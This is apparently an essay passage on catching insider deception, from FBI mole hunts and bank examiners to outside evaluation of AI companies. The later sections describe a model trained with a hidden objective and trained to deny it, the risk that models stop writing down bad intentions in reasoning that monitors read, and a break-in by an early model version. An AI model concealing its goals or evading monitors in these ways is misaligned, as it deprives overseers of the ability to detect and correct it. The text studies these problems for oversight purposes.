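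Enforced leave is meant to catch deceptions that need constant upkeep. American bank regulators have long recommended that employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year while someone else does their work. Jérôme Kerviel took almost no leave in 2007, and he later told investigators that this should have alerted his managers at Société Générale. The ACFE lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs that accompany the largest losses, with a median loss of $250,000.

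That figure does not show how much fraud enforced leave prevents, and most people who skip their holidays are not thieves. The case for enforced leave rests mainly on how frauds like Kerviel's work. He had to keep replacing fictitious trades before anyone checked them, and a stand-in might have found them within days. Ames's spying needed no such upkeep, so he could have gone away for a month without exposing it.

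### The FBI after Hanssen

In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general made 21 recommendations to the FBI. The first was to create a permanent unit at headquarters whose only job was to ask whether a foreign service had penetrated the bureau. The unit would look for patterns in operations that had failed or stopped producing information, and make sure that serious losses led to an investigation. Earlier task forces had each started from scratch, and their members had gone back to other work.

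The FBI created a unit to search for moles in May 2002, but the unit also had to oversee two other programmes, which took up a significant amount of its time. During the follow-up review, the bureau disagreed with the inspector general that the unit should work only on the search, but the inspector general had the better argument. A search for a mole who may not exist has no deadline, so people with other duties will tend to put it off, as the CIA's investigators did between 1988 and 1990.

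The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also found that warning signs might still not reach the unit. Several offices held information about failed polygraphs, odd finances and security breaches, and they could largely decide what to pass on. The bureau did not yet have a fully working central file. Before interviewing an employee for a periodic background check, security officers saw only the questionnaire the employee had filled in.

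Other reforms had gone further. The FBI had made its computer systems more secure, though it kept the details of its monitoring secret. It had asked the CIA to lend an officer to help run the section that investigated possible moles, which would give an outsider a say in whom to suspect. It had also extended random polygraph tests to all employees. The inspector general called these tests a critical deterrent, a stronger claim than the National Research Council's findings support.

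The case of Leandro Aragoncillo tested some of these reforms. The FBI hired him as an intelligence analyst in 2004. A credit report showed heavy debts and a recent large payment to a creditor, but his security file recorded "no pertinent information". He passed a polygraph in which he denied ever disclosing classified information. He later admitted that in his previous job, in the vice president's office, he had already given documents to contacts in the Philippines.

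On 5 November 2004, a fellow analyst saw on Aragoncillo's screen that he had searched the FBI's case system for "Philippines" and "corruption". She knew his group worked on terrorism, and she told the security officer the same day. The officer noted that everyone had been more cautious since the Hanssen case, but he doubted there was a problem. He told her that Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and nobody would do anything improper where others could see it. The FBI arrested Aragoncillo ten months later. He had downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines, 37 of them classified secret.

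This was an improvement on Hanssen's time in one respect, because a colleague recognized a warning sign and reported it within hours. But the security officer explained it away without checking the search records. A single case cannot show how often this happened, but it suggests the FBI taught its staff to report suspicions before it taught its security officers what to do with them.

### Asking someone to disagree

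Some institutions try to correct their assumptions by assigning a person to argue against them. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared these devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Small groups discussed a problem while one member argued against the majority. Groups with a real dissenter produced more original ideas and better solutions. Devil's advocates were less useful, even when they believed the position they were assigned. They also tended to make the other members think of more reasons for the view those members already held.

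Nemeth's groups were judging problems with no clearly correct answer, so the experiments don't show that real dissent makes people right more often. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues studied something closer to an investigation. They had 201 employees and managers make a business decision in groups of three, and watched what information each group asked for. When everyone in a group agreed, the group mostly asked for articles supporting its choice. Including someone who really disagreed reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

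A likely reason is that a devil's advocate disagrees whether or not anything is wrong, so colleagues learn nothing from the disagreement alone. They have better reason to think someone has noticed something when she usually agrees and then changes her mind. A devil's advocate can still be useful if he finds a new fact or can order a check.

Israel's military intelligence service has a small permanent department that argues against the prevailing assessment. The service set it up after Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise in October 1973, and it is known by an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely". The department deals with outside enemies, not internal deception, but it is meant to overcome the same reluctance to question a shared belief. According to Israeli press reports, its head warned in writing in September 2023 that the accepted view of Hamas might be wrong. Senior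 officers still believed that Hamas did not want a war when it attacked on 7 October, killing about 1,200 people.

Real dissenters did no better. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier, and that in July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched it. A colonel dismissed her scenario as imaginary. Nemeth's results are about how dissent affects people's thinking in a discussion, but neither the analyst nor the department could send more troops to the border, and the people who could were not persuaded.

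Institutions can also give everyone a method that forces them to consider alternatives. Richards Heuer, the CIA officer who changed his mind about Yuri Nosenko, designed the best-known one, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst should prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is not always the one with the most in its favour.

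Intelligence services taught the method for years before anyone tested it properly, and the results have been disappointing. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced bias only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned the method. The trained analysts were slightly less accurate than the others. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to add up correctly, then averaging those of several analysts, cut the error by about 61 percent.

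These experiments gave analysts a fixed set of explanations to judge, so they did not test whether the method helps people think of explanations they would rather avoid. That might be its main value in a mole hunt. But the CIA put off listing the employees who might be responsible for its losses even though it already knew that Edward Lee Howard could not explain them all, and a better table would not have done much to prevent that delay.

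### Planting a deceiver

An institution can measure how many deceivers its monitors miss by planting some itself, which it cannot do by counting the ones it catches. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover inspectors got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners must not know what is coming, or the test will measure as little as the rigged exercises at Y-12 did.

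It is much easier to plant a dishonest model than a dishonest employee, who has to deceive real colleagues for months. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an "audit game" in which they trained a model with a hidden objective and asked other researchers to identify that objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated systems that score answers during training, even where this made the answers worse for users. Marks's team had trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They also trained it not to admit its objective.

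Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective. Three of them could examine the training data and the model's weights, and all three found it. They searched the data for suspicious documents and used tools that identify concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only question the model, much as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

The result supports giving auditors more than a chance to talk to the suspect, but the sample is small. A method that succeeds 37 percent of the time would succeed three times in a row about one time in 20, so the true miss rate could be as high as 63 percent. The fourth team may also have been unlucky or less skilled. To be 95 percent confident that a monitor misses fewer than one in 20 deceivers, a company would need to plant 59 deceivers and see the monitor catch them all.

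The teams also had the advantage over a real monitor of knowing there was something to find. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) adds that the planted behaviour was broad, surprising and easy to trigger, so it was unremarkable that auditors with the training data caught it. The game provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would notice a rarer or subtler fault, because a test with a planted deceiver measures the miss rate only for the kind of deceiver the company thought to plant.

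Companies can at least repeat the test cheaply. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that AI agents playing the same game found the hidden objective in about 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Those rates are unimpressive, but few security offices could say how often they detect deception by their own staff.

### What METR changed in 2025

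An outside reviewer can look for mistakes that a company doesn't much want to find. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. An internal team and an outside reviewer, METR, both reviewed the argument.

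METR started work on 20 August 2025 with an unredacted draft of the report. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

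This was a factual error in the company's favour, and Anthropic found it only because an outsider asked a second question. Bowman and colleagues also say that the drafting and the two reviews supported changes to model training that were intended to keep the models' written reasoning honest and easy to monitor. METR listed six significant problems in an earlier version of its review and three in a later one. It still agreed with the main conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much harm.

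The review depended heavily on Anthropic's word. METR wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and changed nothing.

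METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. This turned out to be good advice. When METR published its review of the company's Opus 4.6 report on 12 March 2026, nobody had noticed the January break-in by an early version of that model, so the review could not take it into account. The break-in was discovered later, while material was being gathered for METR.

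Later reviews have gone deeper. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another risk report and described the differences, so readers can see what changed after the company responded. Anthropic has also become more open about its own mistakes. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

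### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes.

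Those redactions soon affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this removal and listed what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of the missing evidence.

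This conflict will probably recur. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that the information companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. An honest company could ask for many of the same redactions as one with something to hide.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what the company and the assessors have said about their tasks.

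| Assessor | Subject | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and the monitors meant to catch it | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
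| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce explains that it can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, but the complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives the directors a source of information that does not pass through the chief executive, which the board lacked in 2023.

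The restrictions on talking to staff are more worrying than the redactions. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

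Fraud examiners learn more from tips than from any other source, and most tips come from employees. An employee who suspects that a manager has hidden a bad result is unlikely to say so with the company in the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Confirming what employees say also has a legitimate purpose, since they can be wrong. The assessors can disclose a refusal to confirm, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the deal.

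### Who pays the evaluator

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. By contrast, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a second reason not to alarm them.

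The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories then polluted less.

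The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a model. But AI companies could copy all of the experiment's main features. Several companies could pay into one fund, somebody else could assign the evaluators, and a second team could repeat part of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators.

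### Bank examiners as a model

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks, but such supervisors have sometimes failed to challenge the banks. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why the New York Fed's supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, who described an organization where staff feared contradicting their superiors and softened their findings to reach consensus. Examiners inside the banks avoided confronting the bankers because they needed their cooperation to get information. One employee reported seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

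Beim's witnesses were explaining a disaster in hindsight, and some may have remembered more deference than there was. A later dispute suggests the problem persisted. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that the bank had no proper policy on conflicts of interest, and she had secretly recorded many of their meetings. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a judge threw out her lawsuit.

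Evaluators at AI companies face much the same pressures. They work among the people they assess, depend on them for explanations, and may want the company to invite them back. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to check it, and quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges goes too far in claiming that METR is no check at all, since METR's questions have already led to a correction of one of Anthropic's claims. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas the law prevents banks from turning examiners away.

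Short assignments might limit capture, though at the speed Beim's witness described, it would set in halfway through Transluce's six weeks. They also leave evaluators less time to learn where a company keeps embarrassing information. AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings about a particular bank are usually confidential. METR can tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic, or that the company has removed evidence, although it cannot order Anthropic to hand over a document or stop training a model.
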